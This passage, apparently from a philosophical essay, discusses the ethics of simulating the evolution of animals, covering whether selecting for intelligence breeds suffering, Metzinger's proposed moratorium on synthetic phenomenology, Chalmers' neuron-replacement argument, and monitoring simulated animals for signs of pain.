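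The objection is harder to dismiss when the predictions are very accurate and the behaviour is complex. Suppose a programmer trains a large neural network on the complete lives of a million simulated animals, and it learns to predict how an animal with any new genome would cope with predators, hunger and rivals. The programmer couldn't tell from its accuracy alone whether the network had learned statistical shortcuts or was running a simplified version of each animal's life.

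A predictor that uses a millionth of the operations needed to simulate a life can't be reproducing that life neuron by neuron, but it could still contain something simpler or shorter that matters morally. A cautious programmer would therefore check both the predictor and the embryos for the same markers. Predictors that only inspect structure are safer, and a much more elaborate one would have to improve accuracy enough to justify the extra risk.

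### Whether selecting for intelligence selects for suffering

Several markers of sentience are also signs of intelligence. An animal that weighs danger against food, or learns new ways to avoid harm, will probably do well on an intelligence test. A program that selects for these abilities is selecting for some of the features that Birch and colleagues treat as evidence of sentience.

Pain could evolve even if nobody programmed it. Edelman says the capacity for pain may emerge in artificial systems under selection if the way they work can change and they pass on the changes. He cites evolutionary simulations in which a mixture of positive and negative states motivated agents better than positive states alone. Metzinger goes further, assuming that suffering is necessary for autonomous self-motivation and truly intelligent behaviour. He also expects unavoidable suffering to become commercially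 attractive if it makes artificial systems learn faster.

The simulations don't show that the agents suffered, because an agent can use a signal that represents failure without feeling anything. Metzinger himself allows that a rational artificial agent could lack the human drive to stay alive at any cost, and that future systems might represent their frustrated preferences without suffering.

Selection for intelligence would cause this problem with or without a screen. If two programs produce equally intelligent animals, the one that grows fewer animals along the way will usually cause less suffering. But the screen could make the problem worse if embryos with the markers get the best early scores. For example, embryos with large integrating regions might become more intelligent adults. If the program favoured them, these regions would become larger and appear earlier. The cut-off would then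 also have to be earlier, leaving less development to score.

A programmer could select against strong damage signals as well as for intelligence, but lineages might evolve other signals that feel just as bad. Another idea is to build minds that can detach from their own bad states by recognising them as mere representations. Edelman developed this idea with a colleague and later questioned it. Metzinger cites the two colleagues' warning that this ability would take extra computation. Evolution would therefore tend to remove it unless the programmer protected it.

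### Not running the experiment at all

Metzinger calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Simulating the evolution of animals with complex nervous systems would almost certainly fall under the ban. He describes biological evolution as the first explosion of suffering on this planet, and simulated evolution would come very close to repeating it.

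He argues that without a good theory of consciousness or suffering, nobody can calculate the size of the risk, and that taking an incalculable risk on this scale is unethical. Early screening might reduce the number of animals by a factor of 5.8, but nobody could say how much suffering would still remain.

Metzinger considers four conditions necessary for suffering. The system must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, represent something as bad for itself, and be unable to recognise that this representation is only a representation. He puts his own ethical cut-off at the conscious self-model, however rudimentary. In a developing organism, this might come later than the sample rule's cut-off, because a brain could combine its senses before it had a model of itself. But nobody knows how to find a conscious self-model by searching the wiring of an evolved brain.

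*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology (2024)* argues that the proposed ban is unsound as formulated and rests on a category error. If large-scale simulations with conscious minds become feasible, Saad gives only about a 5% chance that a universal ban will stop people from running them on a large scale. Metzinger concedes that research meant to prevent artificial suffering could produce the first instance of it. Finding the cut-off stage might be an example, if researchers had to grow brains beyond it to learn where it was.

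A researcher can decline to run the experiment without waiting for a ban, and declining prevents more suffering than any screen could. So a good screen isn't a reason to start, because the researcher would still have to justify creating the animals that pass it. The case for screening is strongest when the experiment will go ahead anyway.

### Creating only minds that people can monitor

A less restrictive proposal would allow advanced digital minds, but only if people could tell what those minds were experiencing. People could then monitor them and intervene before the minds suffered.

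The proposal depends on an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. If the finished electronic brain experienced colours differently, the experience would have to change substantially during some short stretch of the process. If the surgeons then switched back and forth across that stretch, the person's experience would flip between, say, red and green, but the person would notice nothing and report no change, because the chips do the same job as the neurons. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that the experience would stay the same throughout. If he is right, people can know what a digital mind experiences when such a gradual series of replacements connects it to a normal human brain.

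A detailed copy of a human brain could pass this test. An animal evolved in simulation almost certainly couldn't, because every step has to preserve the way the brain works, and the animal's brain would work differently from any human's. Starting from a real animal's brain wouldn't help much, since nobody knows from the inside what a fish or a fly experiences. The proposal would therefore rule out most sophisticated evolved minds. It leaves open how advanced a system must be before the test applies, so a simulated worm might be exempt.

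A programmer who went ahead anyway could still monitor the surviving animals. The program can record every neuron, and it could stop a test whenever activity in the pathway from the damage sensors to the integrating region became too strong. Without a way to connect that activity to an experience, the threshold would be a guess. If animals whose tests end early leave fewer offspring, selection will favour animals that suffer less, but also animals whose suffering the monitor fails to detect.
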